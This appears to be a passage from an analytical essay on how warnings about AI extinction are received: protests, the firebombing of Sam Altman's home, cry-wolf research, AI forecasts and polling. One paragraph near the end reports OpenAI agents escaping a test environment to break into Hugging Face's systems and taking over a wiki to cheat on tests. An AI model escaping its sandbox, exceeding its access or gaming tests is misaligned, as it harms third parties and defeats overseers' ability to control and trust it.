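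Other protesters against AI companies appeal to injustice, which requires no prediction. In July 2026, the groups Tesla Takedown and Stop the Money Pipeline reportedly laid body bags outside OpenAI's headquarters to protest its work with the Department of Defense. *Body Bags Found Outside OpenAI HQ* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that a banner beside the bags carried the names of children killed when an American bomb hit a school in Iran. Bereaved parents have an even more direct grievance. A lawsuit followed the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager whose death the press linked to an AI chatbot, and participants in focus groups described by Trippenbach and colleagues kept returning to cases like his.

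The two kinds of message lead to different demands. A protester who is angry about bombing may be satisfied if OpenAI gives up its military work, and a parent may be satisfied with a ban on chatbots for children. Neither change would slow the development of superintelligence. Anger about present harms could still help a campaign for an AI treaty by bringing in people who already distrust the companies, but the campaign would have to persuade them that superintelligence is dangerous.

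Trippenbach and colleagues think there is already a broader grievance to draw on. In their five-country survey, women and people on lower incomes worried more about AI, and only 31% of the public were confident that AI would benefit humanity. In a separate survey on trust, poorer people were more distrustful of institutions and more likely to feel aggrieved. Trippenbach and colleagues infer from the two surveys that most people see AI as one part of a system that makes their lives "more pressured and less stable", rather than as a problem in itself.

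That explanation is plausible, but income could be related to both attitudes without one attitude explaining the other. Their own message test also gives the explanation little support. If people mainly saw AI as part of an unfair system, messages about inequality should have done well, yet respondents tended to pick them as among the least compelling. People aged 25 to 34 were the exception, and responded to inequality more than to any other theme. This fits van Zomeren and colleagues' finding that younger people act more readily on a sense of injustice.

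Even if the inference is right, it may be less useful to campaigners than it seems. Injustice and efficacy both predicted protest less strongly for structural grievances, such as those against a whole system, than for grievances about a particular event. A plan to build a data centre nearby is a particular event, much like the planned wind farm that van Zomeren and colleagues give as an example, and Americans have organised against data centres far more than against superintelligence. People may also treat a shared problem as a private one. Workers who think it is up to them to retrain may feel deprived as individuals, which leads to collective action less often than feeling that their whole group is losing out.

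No published poll seems to have asked people how angry they are with AI companies and whether they would act on that anger. The nearest evidence is widespread distrust of the companies' leaders, but people can distrust an executive without being angry at him. Researchers could separate distrust from anger by giving all participants the same account of how AI might cause extinction and telling a random half which companies are taking the risk and what their leaders have said about it.

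### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The main objection to apocalyptic warnings about AI is that they may lead someone to violence. Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. It set fire to a gate, and nobody was hurt. Shortly afterwards, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly threatening to burn down the building. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and arson, among other offences.

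Investigators say the suspect carried a document that set out his opposition to AI and named executives of AI companies, which suggests a political motive (IBTimes UK, *Suspect Who Threw Molotov at Sam Altman's Mansion Motivated By Anti-AI Stance*, 2026). The Decoder's *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes "A Eulogy for Man", one of six essays he published between January and March. He wrote that humanity was creating something that might destroy it because "a few insecure men at the top decided so", and that the choice had "already been made for us". He therefore had someone to blame and seems to have thought that nobody would consult people like him, which in Turner's terms is high anger with low efficacy.

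He was also a member of PauseAI's online chat server. In December he wrote there, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that the group would ban anyone who called for violence. PauseAI removed him after the attack. The group had therefore applied a rule against inciting violence months before the attack, but if he did carry it out, the warning was not enough to prevent it.

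The attack may have had other causes. Altman first connected it with a critical article about him, probably a New Yorker profile that questioned whether people could trust him, according to Hindustan Times' *Who is Daniel Alejandro Moreno-Gama?*. Accusing one man of dishonesty is different from predicting human extinction. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that new details about the suspect's mental health emerged at a hearing in July. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported in June that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel to ask for a late checkout, and who they thought might have helped him. Two days after the fire, someone in a passing car fired a gun near the same house. Police arrested two people, but nobody has confirmed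 a link between the incidents.

### Whether warnings lead to violence

Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, argues that people who expect the end of the world tolerate more risk and are readier to support or commit extreme acts to prevent it. Besides the San Francisco case, she cites Ted Kaczynski, who bombed people for nearly 20 years because he believed modern technology would end in disaster, and the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity. She compares them with Islamic State and with white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse. She criticizes mainly industry leaders, including Altman, Musk and Peter Thiel, rather than activists, and wants them to be open about risks while avoiding "doomerism".

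The examples show that some violent people hold apocalyptic beliefs, but Abrams would need to show that people with such beliefs are violent more often than other people. She cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans believed that they were living in the end times. If the poll was right, well over 90 million adults held the belief that she thinks encourages extreme acts, and almost none of them attacked anyone. Similar beliefs may also have very different effects in organisations with opposite rules. Islamic State told its followers to kill, while PauseAI threatens to ban people who call for violence.

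Her advice is also difficult to follow. She wants the discussion to rest on "facts and not fear", but the people who warn of extinction mostly think they are reporting a fact about the risk. A scientist who believes there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone can leave out the Hollywood imagery, but he can't state his view accurately without frightening people.

The best evidence on what turns anger towards violence comes from *Fueling the fire* (Turner et al., 2026), which analysed a survey of 1,713 American adults from the weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Among people who thought the government doesn't listen to people like them, greater anger about the election went with more support for political violence and undemocratic practices. Among people who thought it does listen, moderate anger went with slightly more support for violence, but extreme anger did not. *Political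 anger fuels support for violence mainly when voters feel ignored* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Turner's caution that the findings don't mean anger causes violence, and that most angry people never support it. Respondents answered the survey only once, and it measured approval of violence, not violence itself.

Experiments have given conflicting answers about whether stirring up grievances makes people more tolerant of violence. *Angry losers* reports two preregistered experiments that reminded supporters of the losing side about their defeat in the 2022 or 2024 American elections, and found no effect on anti-democratic attitudes. But PsyPost's *Election fraud claims heighten support for violence among Republicans but not Democrats* describes a study in which politicians' allegations of election fraud raised support for violence in only one party. A reminder of losing is unpleasant, but an allegation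 of fraud also gives people someone to blame and lowers efficacy by suggesting that voting may not work. A message that reckless companies control Congress and are about to kill everyone would do the same.

If a court convicts Moreno-Gama and accepts the prosecutors' account of his motive, the case will show that someone who feared extinction from AI could attack a person over it. It won't show that reading warnings caused him to attack, or how many others might do the same. Experiments can't supply that number either. If warnings reached 100 million people and drove one in ten million to violence, there would be ten attacks, enough to kill people and badly damage the campaign. An experiment with 10,000 people would have about one chance in a thousand of including even one of the attackers. The finding that fear appeals don't backfire on average therefore gives no reassurance about rare violence.

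Campaigners can still lower the risk without hiding what they believe. Turner's results suggest that they should avoid telling people that nobody in power will ever listen, and should offer lawful ways to act, which would also make their warnings more persuasive. Accusing a named chief executive probably makes people angrier than criticising an industry, but it also gives a would-be attacker a target whose address may be easy to find. Campaigners can instead direct the anger at a company's decision or a missing law, and name the officials who could change it.

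## Dated predictions that fail

People may also dismiss a warning because earlier ones proved false. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Someone who saw a January 2026 headline about an expert's prediction that humanity would end in 2027 may pay less attention to the next warning if humanity survives into 2028.

### False alarms about shocks, ice and tornadoes

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the effect in experiments published in 1984. He threatened volunteers with an electric shock, announced it in stages, and sometimes called it off. After a cancelled shock, people tended to be less afraid at the next warning. In some versions they could protect themselves, and most who did so acted as soon as the first stage began.

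*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) examined decisions rather than fear. Its 354 participants repeatedly chose whether to salt a town's roads before a cold night, using a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid that sometimes gave false alarms. More false alarms made people moderately less willing to follow the advice. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the researchers called this the first evidence from a controlled experiment of a cry-wolf effect in weather decisions. Other researchers cite the same experiment as evidence against the effect, because lowering the false-alarm rate did not significantly improve compliance. Both readings could be right if only large differences in the rate matter.

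About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, and the share varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter analysed tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms, after allowing for the tornado's strength and how early the warning came. An increase of one standard deviation in an area's share of false alarms was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. Areas may differ in other ways that affect deaths, but this is the strongest evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths.

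Survey results are mixed. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 adults in 12 southeastern states and compared their answers with their counties' warning records. For about 30% of participants, every local warning in the previous five years had been a false alarm. The local false-alarm rate did not predict whether people said they had taken shelter or other precautions. Most residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their impressions of the local false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate.

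Oddly, people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to say they had acted, perhaps because people who follow the weather closely both notice more false alarms and take more precautions. An earlier survey of 804 people, which Lim and colleagues review, also found that residents didn't know their county's false alarm record, but in that survey people in counties with more false alarms did act less. The research suggests that false alarms make people somewhat less responsive to warnings, but that most people don't stop responding.

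### Why extinction is different

Residents know within an hour or so whether a tornado warning was correct, and another may follow next month. They can learn from experience that one warning in four is followed by a tornado, and they occasionally see the damage. People can't learn the accuracy of extinction forecasts this way, because no one would survive if one came true.

Needless precautions against AI can also do more harm. A family that shelters from a tornado that never comes loses half an hour, whereas a country that halts AI needlessly might lose years of medical research. Voters may therefore be less forgiving of a false alarm about AI than residents are of one from the weather service. Warnings about AI also come from many people with different views, while tornado warnings come from a single agency, so listeners who don't distinguish between the people warning about AI may hold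 one speaker's missed date against all the others.

Forecasts of climate catastrophe are a closer comparison. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, point out that people only ever see apocalyptic forecasts fail. According to a press release reposted by Michie (2021) in *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts*, they collected 79 such forecasts going back to the first Earth Day in 1970, and all 48 that had expired by the end of 2020 were wrong. Fischbeck also criticized the forecasters' lack of doubt, saying that many "never admitted to any uncertainty about the date".

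How much 48 failed forecasts should count against the next one depends on how confident the forecasters were. If each catastrophe had an independent 2% chance, all 48 forecasts would fail about 38% of the time, so the record would be unsurprising. If the forecasters were nearly certain, the record shows that their certainty was unreliable.

The public is more likely to hear confident forecasts. Rode and Fischbeck found that forecasts mentioning uncertainty had a smaller presence online, and that scientists mentioned it far more often than non-scientists. They suggest that the media may be biased against uncertainty rather than against science. But some non-scientists are famous, and their forecasts might have spread just as widely with caveats, so the comparison can't show that adding a caveat to a warning about AI would shrink its audience.

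### What happened to the AI forecasts

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025, is the best-known dated forecast about AI. It describes in detail how companies might automate AI research and then build superintelligence. It has two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race. In the race ending, AI kills everyone by the middle of 2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). The writers presented this as one possible future.

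The 2027 in the title was their most likely year for AGI, meaning AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. It was not their median, the date by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 16% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 84% chance that AGI arrives in another year, and the median is 2030.

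Many journalists missed the distinction. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, lists misleading headlines from January 2026 in its post *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. One, in the magazine Inc, began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". It presented the most likely year for AGI as the year of extinction, but even the scenario's race ending put extinction three years later. Several reports also exaggerated how far the forecast had moved by comparing the old most likely year with a new median.

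The forecasts really had moved later, however. The group's record of when two of its members expected AGI shows movement in both directions:

| Date of estimate | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In January, newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, for instance, said that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". But in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding at AI companies from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their estimates slightly earlier.

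In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They defined this roughly as the point at which a company that could keep only its AI researchers or its best human ones would choose the AI. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate. They calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

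If METR is right, that August forecast was much too slow, which is the opposite of a false alarm. METR's figure is uncertain, and METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. A forecaster who had kept to 2027 throughout would have looked stubborn in January and prescient in November, without having reasoned any better.

Forecasters may also lose trust by honestly revising their predictions. In experiments at Joslyn's laboratory, people trusted a source of storm forecasts more when its successive forecasts agreed. Forecasters could keep their predictions artificially steady to look reliable, but this would make the predictions less accurate.

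At a briefing in September 2026, members of Congress asked the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton how long they had to act. He replied, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He was estimating how long lawmakers had to introduce safeguards, not when a catastrophe would happen, and said that many researchers expected superintelligence in a few years. Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* reported that humans had about a year to control AI, which is easier to mistake for a date of doom. If September 2027 passes without a law or a catastrophe, Hinton could still be right, since the chance to act might have ended without anyone noticing. That makes his estimate very hard to check.

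In an older case, OpenAI announced the text-generating model GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version because people might use it for fake news or spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 looks harmless beside later systems, so people who call newer warnings marketing can easily cite it as a precedent. But OpenAI had warned that misuse was possible, without predicting that it would happen by a certain date.

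| Case | Claim | Classification in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The year in *AI 2027* | The most likely year for AGI | Most likely year misread as a deadline |
| The same group's later estimates | Medians that moved later, then earlier | Revised forecast |
| The race ending of *AI 2027* | Everyone is dead by mid-2030 | Still open |
| Hinton's answer to Congress | Lawmakers have about a year to act | Still open, and not a date of doom |
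| GPT-2 | People might misuse the full model | Closest to a failed prediction, though undated |

None of these is a dated forecast of catastrophe whose date has passed. Critics of AI warnings therefore have far fewer failed predictions to cite than critics of climate forecasts do. They may soon have more, because many people will treat the end of 2027 as a deadline.

### What one quiet year should change

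Several prominent people put the chance of a catastrophe from AI at 10% or more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives 10–20% for Hinton and 10–25% for Amodei, without a date for either. Hinton said that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Suppose a nurse adopts the low end of these estimates and gives a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years, spread evenly over the decade. A year then passes without a catastrophe.

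Imagine 1,000 possible futures that match her beliefs. A catastrophe happens in 100 of them, ten in each year. The quiet year rules out the ten futures in which it would have struck in the first year, so 990 remain, and 90 of those contain a catastrophe in the following nine years. Her estimate for the rest of the decade should therefore be

90 / 990 ≈ 9.1%.

Most of that small drop reflects the shorter time left, not a change in how dangerous she thinks AI is. To separate the two, suppose her 10% comes from a 20% chance that the campaigners are right about AI and, if they are, a 50% chance of catastrophe within the decade. If they are wrong, there is no danger. In 200 of the 1,000 futures the campaigners are right, and the quiet year rules out ten of these, so her belief in them should become

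190 / 990 ≈ 19.2%.

Her estimate falls by less than one percentage point. Even after ten years without a catastrophe, it would be 100 out of 900, or about 11%. If she expects most of the danger late in the decade, when AI is more powerful, the first year without a catastrophe should lower her estimate even less. She would learn more from news about how fast AI is improving than from the absence of a catastrophe.

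Suppose instead that a speaker says there is a 90% chance of catastrophe this year. The nurse again gives a 20% chance that he is right about AI, and sees no danger if he is wrong. Out of 1,000 possible futures, he is right in 200, and catastrophe strikes this year in 180 of those. After a quiet year, only 20 of the futures where he is right remain, along with the 800 where he is wrong, so her belief in him should fall from 20% to about 2.4%.

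The two speakers deserve very different treatment, but an audience can easily confuse them. Someone who reads only the headline learns that an expert predicted the end of the world, but not that the expert gave it a 10% chance. People also tend to judge a forecast by whether the event happened, as if the forecaster had said yes or no. If careful speakers gave ten unrelated disasters a 10% chance each, about nine would not happen, and an audience judging this way would call the speakers wrong each time. People who already suspect that AI warnings are marketing have a further reason to remember the misses.

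Nobody seems to have tested whether missed AI forecasts reduce trust, so campaigners have to extrapolate from evidence about weather forecasts. Researchers could test this by showing some people the Inc headline and others the explanation added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, which says that 2027 was only its writers' most likely year. Both groups would then imagine reading a new warning from the *AI 2027* team in 2028, with no AGI yet, and rate how much they trusted it. This would measure how people expect to react, which may differ from how they react when the year passes.

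### The cost of never naming a date

A campaigner could avoid these problems by never giving a date, but then nobody could tell whether she was wrong. If she says only that AI will probably kill everyone "eventually", a year without catastrophe doesn't disprove her claim, but sceptics have no reason to trust her either. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose to be specific because claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague". Their scenario also drew attention that vaguer warnings rarely get. Nearly a million people visited its website within weeks, and Vice President JD Vance referred to it in an interview. The writing and the detail may have attracted as much of that attention as the year in the title.

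Dates also affect what people should do. A senator can reasonably leave a treaty to her successors if she thinks superintelligence is 40 years away, but not if she thinks it is two years away. Forecasters who privately expect it soon but say only "some day" would mislead her about the fact that matters most to her decision.

Mackie (2016), in *‘Deaf Ears'*, writes that emergency officials who worry about tiring the public may also play down floods and bushfires or delay warning about them. When the danger is real, people have less time to protect themselves. AI laws take time to draft and pass, and treaties must also be negotiated, so delaying a warning about AI could do more harm than delaying one about a flood.

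The date of a predicted catastrophe matters even to people who would be frightened either way, because a 20-year delay would give governments far more time to prepare. Some readers still don't care much about the exact date. The NESS (2026), a sceptics' blog, acknowledged the benefit of extra time but treated the timeline as a minor criticism of *AI 2027*, and asked whether adding 20 years to the scenario would make anyone feel much better.

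Forecasters can give a date without staking all their credibility on it. Rode and Fischbeck advise climate scientists to make smaller, shorter-term predictions, so that people can judge their accuracy before having to believe the big ones. An AI forecaster could predict, for instance, what share of a company's research will be automated by next summer. In an experiment that simulated decisions about when to sound a siren, people were more likely to act on a probability than on a simple recommendation, which they followed less after false alarms. Combining the two had most of the benefits of each.

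Hinton could have told Congress that he saw, say, a 70% chance that safeguards would come too late if they weren't in place within a year, and that he expected the danger itself a few years after that. This would have made a worse headline, but nobody could fairly have called him wrong in September 2027 merely because no catastrophe had happened yet.

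## How the most extreme warnings were received

The bluntest warnings about AI became more specific between 2023 and 2026. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 called extinction from AI a risk but gave no probability or date. In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods. A year later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed with him.

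| Warning | How likely is extinction? | By when? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, 2023 | A risk, with no number | No date | Make it a global priority |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Near certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods | No date | Nobody builds it |
| Coxon, 2026 | It "could" happen | End of the decade | Perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable |
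| Hubinger, 2026 | More than 10% | Within a decade | None, and he said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence |

Yudkowsky and Soares make the strongest claim, but it is conditional on someone building a superintelligence. A year without catastrophe doesn't count against it if nobody has built one, and readers can see from the condition what to prevent. Coxon and Hubinger make weaker claims, but with dates that people can later hold against them.

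Coxon's dates also varied between interviews. According to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. According to SmarterArticles, he gave the BBC two years as a worst case, and six months to a year in one scenario. These statements may be consistent, because losing control of AI and dying from it are different events, but few people will have followed all the interviews.

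### Reception of the 2023 statement

In July 2023, YouGov showed the exact wording of the 2023 sentence to 1,001 American voters on behalf of the AI Policy Institute, and 70% agreed with it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites this poll alongside a 2024 survey in which only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. Students and voters differ in many ways, so the gap is hard to explain. Agreeing that something should be a global priority also doesn't commit anyone to a policy, so the 70% may include many people who would oppose any particular law.

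Trippenbach and colleagues looked for a lasting effect in worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the statement came out, though from a very low base. The international AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023 had little effect on them. Searches are a rough measure of concern, as Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge, and someone who has read about the statement in a newspaper may feel no need to look it up. Still, if the statement had started a lasting public debate, searches would probably show some sign of it.

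### Why say the worst plainly?

The main reason Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die is that they believe it, but Soares has also argued that plain speaking works better. In a June 2025 essay on courage in talking about AI danger, he wrote that listeners take their cue from the speaker. He argued that people are more likely to take extinction seriously when a scientist describes it as calmly as any other serious danger than when she seems embarrassed to mention it, which teaches them that it is an embarrassing thing to worry about.

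LBC's *They're gambling with our lives* (2026) quotes posts in which Coxon made a related complaint, that many AI executives and senior researchers soften their wording in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If ten researchers each privately put the chance of extinction at 20% but tell reporters that AI carries serious risks that companies must manage, a reader can't distinguish them from ten who put it at 0.1% and say the same thing. If Coxon is right about his colleagues, the public has been underestimating how worried they are.

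Others appeal to people's right to know. When a reader objected to counting newly terrified people as a success, a representative of the Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about such dangers, replied that people can handle the emotions. He said he knew nobody who wished they had never learned about climate change in the 1990s, but many who would be angry if someone had deliberately kept it from them.

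These arguments support telling people what one believes and how sure one is, as Hubinger did when he gave a number. They don't support a speaker who privately thinks extinction has a 15% chance but says "everyone dies" to get attention. They also don't settle whether plain wording persuades more people. In the Oxford experiment, readers found the fearful article less credible than the others, although it raised their perception of the risk most. No published experiment seems to have tested Soares's claim directly by presenting the same speaker's view in both plain and softened words.

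### The book and the polls

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached the New York Times bestseller list. People outside the field endorsed it, including Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and the actor Stephen Fry. Reviewers were divided. The Guardian's reviewer took the argument seriously, while New Scientist ran its review under a headline denying that AI would kill us all.

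None of this shows how many people the book persuaded. A bestseller list ranks one week's sales, and several thousand copies can be enough to get on it. Even if the book had made 200,000 Americans newly afraid of extinction, the share of adults who fear it would have risen by less than 0.1 percentage points. A book can noticeably affect a national poll only through the articles, interviews and events around it. Praise from a figure like Bernanke may matter more than sales, because it helps politicians raise the subject without seeming eccentric.

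YouGov has the best polls for comparing opinion before and after the warnings. It has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will end the human race.

| When | Who answered | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 1,989 adults | Apparently 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| September 2026 | Liberals | 61%, up from 42% in 2023 |
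| September 2026 | Conservatives | 44%, against 45% in 2023 |

Concern about AI seems to have declined in the year after the first big wave of warnings, even though AI was improving quickly. It fell seven points between November 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and late 2024 (MarketingProfs, *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*), a larger drop than chance would usually produce in samples of this size. In the 2024 poll, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of the public.

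Concern was growing again before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. A 2025 YouGov poll found more people concerned about extinction than in March of that year. There is no good comparison for the months after the book came out. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* put the share at 41%, but the question was about "a technology" and did not name AI. The book may have contributed to the later rise among liberals, but nobody can separate its effect from that of three years of other news.

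These polls also don't show how likely people think extinction is, because the question was about how concerned they were. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may still say they are very concerned because it would be so terrible. Someone who thinks it is quite likely may say they aren't concerned because they have decided that nothing can be done.

### September 2026

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026. His post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, though one person can account for several views. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and employees there own none of their shares until they have stayed six. He therefore had no shares that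 could gain value if he made AI sound powerful, which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing. Hubinger's agreement is easier to dismiss that way because he still works at Anthropic, although admitting that the company has no plan for its most dangerous product seems unlikely to help sell it.

According to SmarterArticles, President Trump said on 11 September that he had no concerns about extinction and worried instead about losing the AI race, and he was soon calling such fears a hoax. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes a Washington forum on 15 September that Senator Sanders headlined with former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, so Coxon should not be credited with it.

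Polls taken soon afterwards found widespread fear, including the Politico poll in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. That poll did not repeat an earlier question, so it can't show how much the fear had grown. In the Quinnipiac University Poll in late September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. This opinion may have changed little because the warnings were about a future catastrophe rather than AI's present effect on people's lives.

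A party divide appears to be growing. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. YouGov ran the poll on 18–21 September, about a week after Trump first dismissed the warnings. People may have followed their party's leaders, or Democrats may have had other risks in mind, such as environmental damage.

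The warnings also coincided with alarming events. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Just before Coxon resigned, Reuters revealed that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki and used it to cheat in tests. Coxon called incidents like the one at Hugging Face "warning shots". A poll can't show whether people who became more worried in September were reacting to the researchers, to what the agents had done or to both.

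### Tests of whether warnings raise concern

*The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* (Georgiadis, 2023) was an early attempt to measure whether warnings of extinction by AI change people's beliefs. Georgiadis asked 500 people how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a century, before and after they read a news article or watched a video, such as an interview with Elon Musk. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did.

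Her participants started with little awareness of the subject. The Observatory, for which she did the study, asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and more than 90% left out AI. Part of the increase in 2023 therefore came from people learning of the idea, which most Americans had heard of by 2026.

The study had no control group, so some of the 6.8-percentage-point rise may come from participants guessing what the researcher hoped to hear. Georgiadis also counted participants as more aware if they ranked AI higher among extinction risks after the article or video, and treated a lower ranking as no effect. On average, 40% of participants met this test. If people had just answered a little differently the second time, with 30% moving AI up and 30% moving it down, Georgiadis's method would still count 30% as more aware. The average estimate doesn't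 have this problem, because increases and decreases cancel out.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the Zurich experiments with headlines. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, each with a short introductory text, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they sounded alike. The existential risk headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment, in February 2024, and by 0.25 points in the third, that June.

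If answers on such a scale have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, these effects are a little over 0.2 standard deviations, slightly less than the average for fear appeals. In the third experiment, participants also answered on a ten-point scale, where the increase was 0.31 points. That is a smaller part of the scale, and the increase was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi acknowledge that their question about capability may have mixed up how likely a catastrophe is with how bad it would be.

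The experiments are good evidence that in 2024 a few alarming headlines could make Americans see a catastrophe as somewhat more possible. They are weaker evidence about 2026, after two more years of warnings. They also measured whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the article focuses on ratings of risk.

### The Harvard event

In March 2026, Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote, to an audience at Harvard. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares ran the survey themselves, so Soares helped measure the effect of his own talk.

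About 180 people came, and 89 of them estimated existential risk both before and after. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change. People chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and 50% and 70% are the midpoints of those two ranges, so the median could not have risen by less than 20 points. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 chose a higher range afterwards, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

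| How much they had read or heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The experts' decline comes from just two people. Attendees also became more confident in their estimates, and the share who strongly agreed with the 2023 statement rose from 73% to 85%.

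These people were far from typical. Even before the talk, their average estimate was well above the 16% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, though that survey did not ask them to assume unimpeded development. After an hour with Soares, they may also have felt some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered only the survey before the talk. If they were less impressed, the results from the 89 who answered both surveys overstate the effect. Nobody followed up to see whether the new estimates lasted or whether anyone acted on them.

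The event counts against the idea that people will refuse to listen when told that everyone will die. Attendees came knowing the title, heard the objections, and mostly kept their views or moved towards Soares's.

### How extinction came last

The strongest evidence against the bluntest warnings is Trippenbach and colleagues' message ranking from a month after the book appeared, in which jobs came first and extinction last. People picked the best and worst message in each small set, a method called maximum difference scaling.

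Each of the 1,063 participants judged 15 sets of four messages, which makes 63,780 showings. Divided among 18 messages, that is about 3,540 showings each, so each person saw each message three or four times. If people chose at random, a message would be the best of its four in a quarter of its showings, about 890 times, and the worst equally often. A simple score subtracts the number of times people chose it as worst from the number of times they chose it as best, and divides by its showings. A message that 700 people chose as best and 1,060 as worst would score

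(700 − 1,060) / 3,540 ≈ −0.10.

Each message was shown so many times that chance would usually shift its score by only about 0.02 in either direction, or somewhat more because the same person judged each message repeatedly. The order of the 18 messages is therefore probably not due to who happened to take part.

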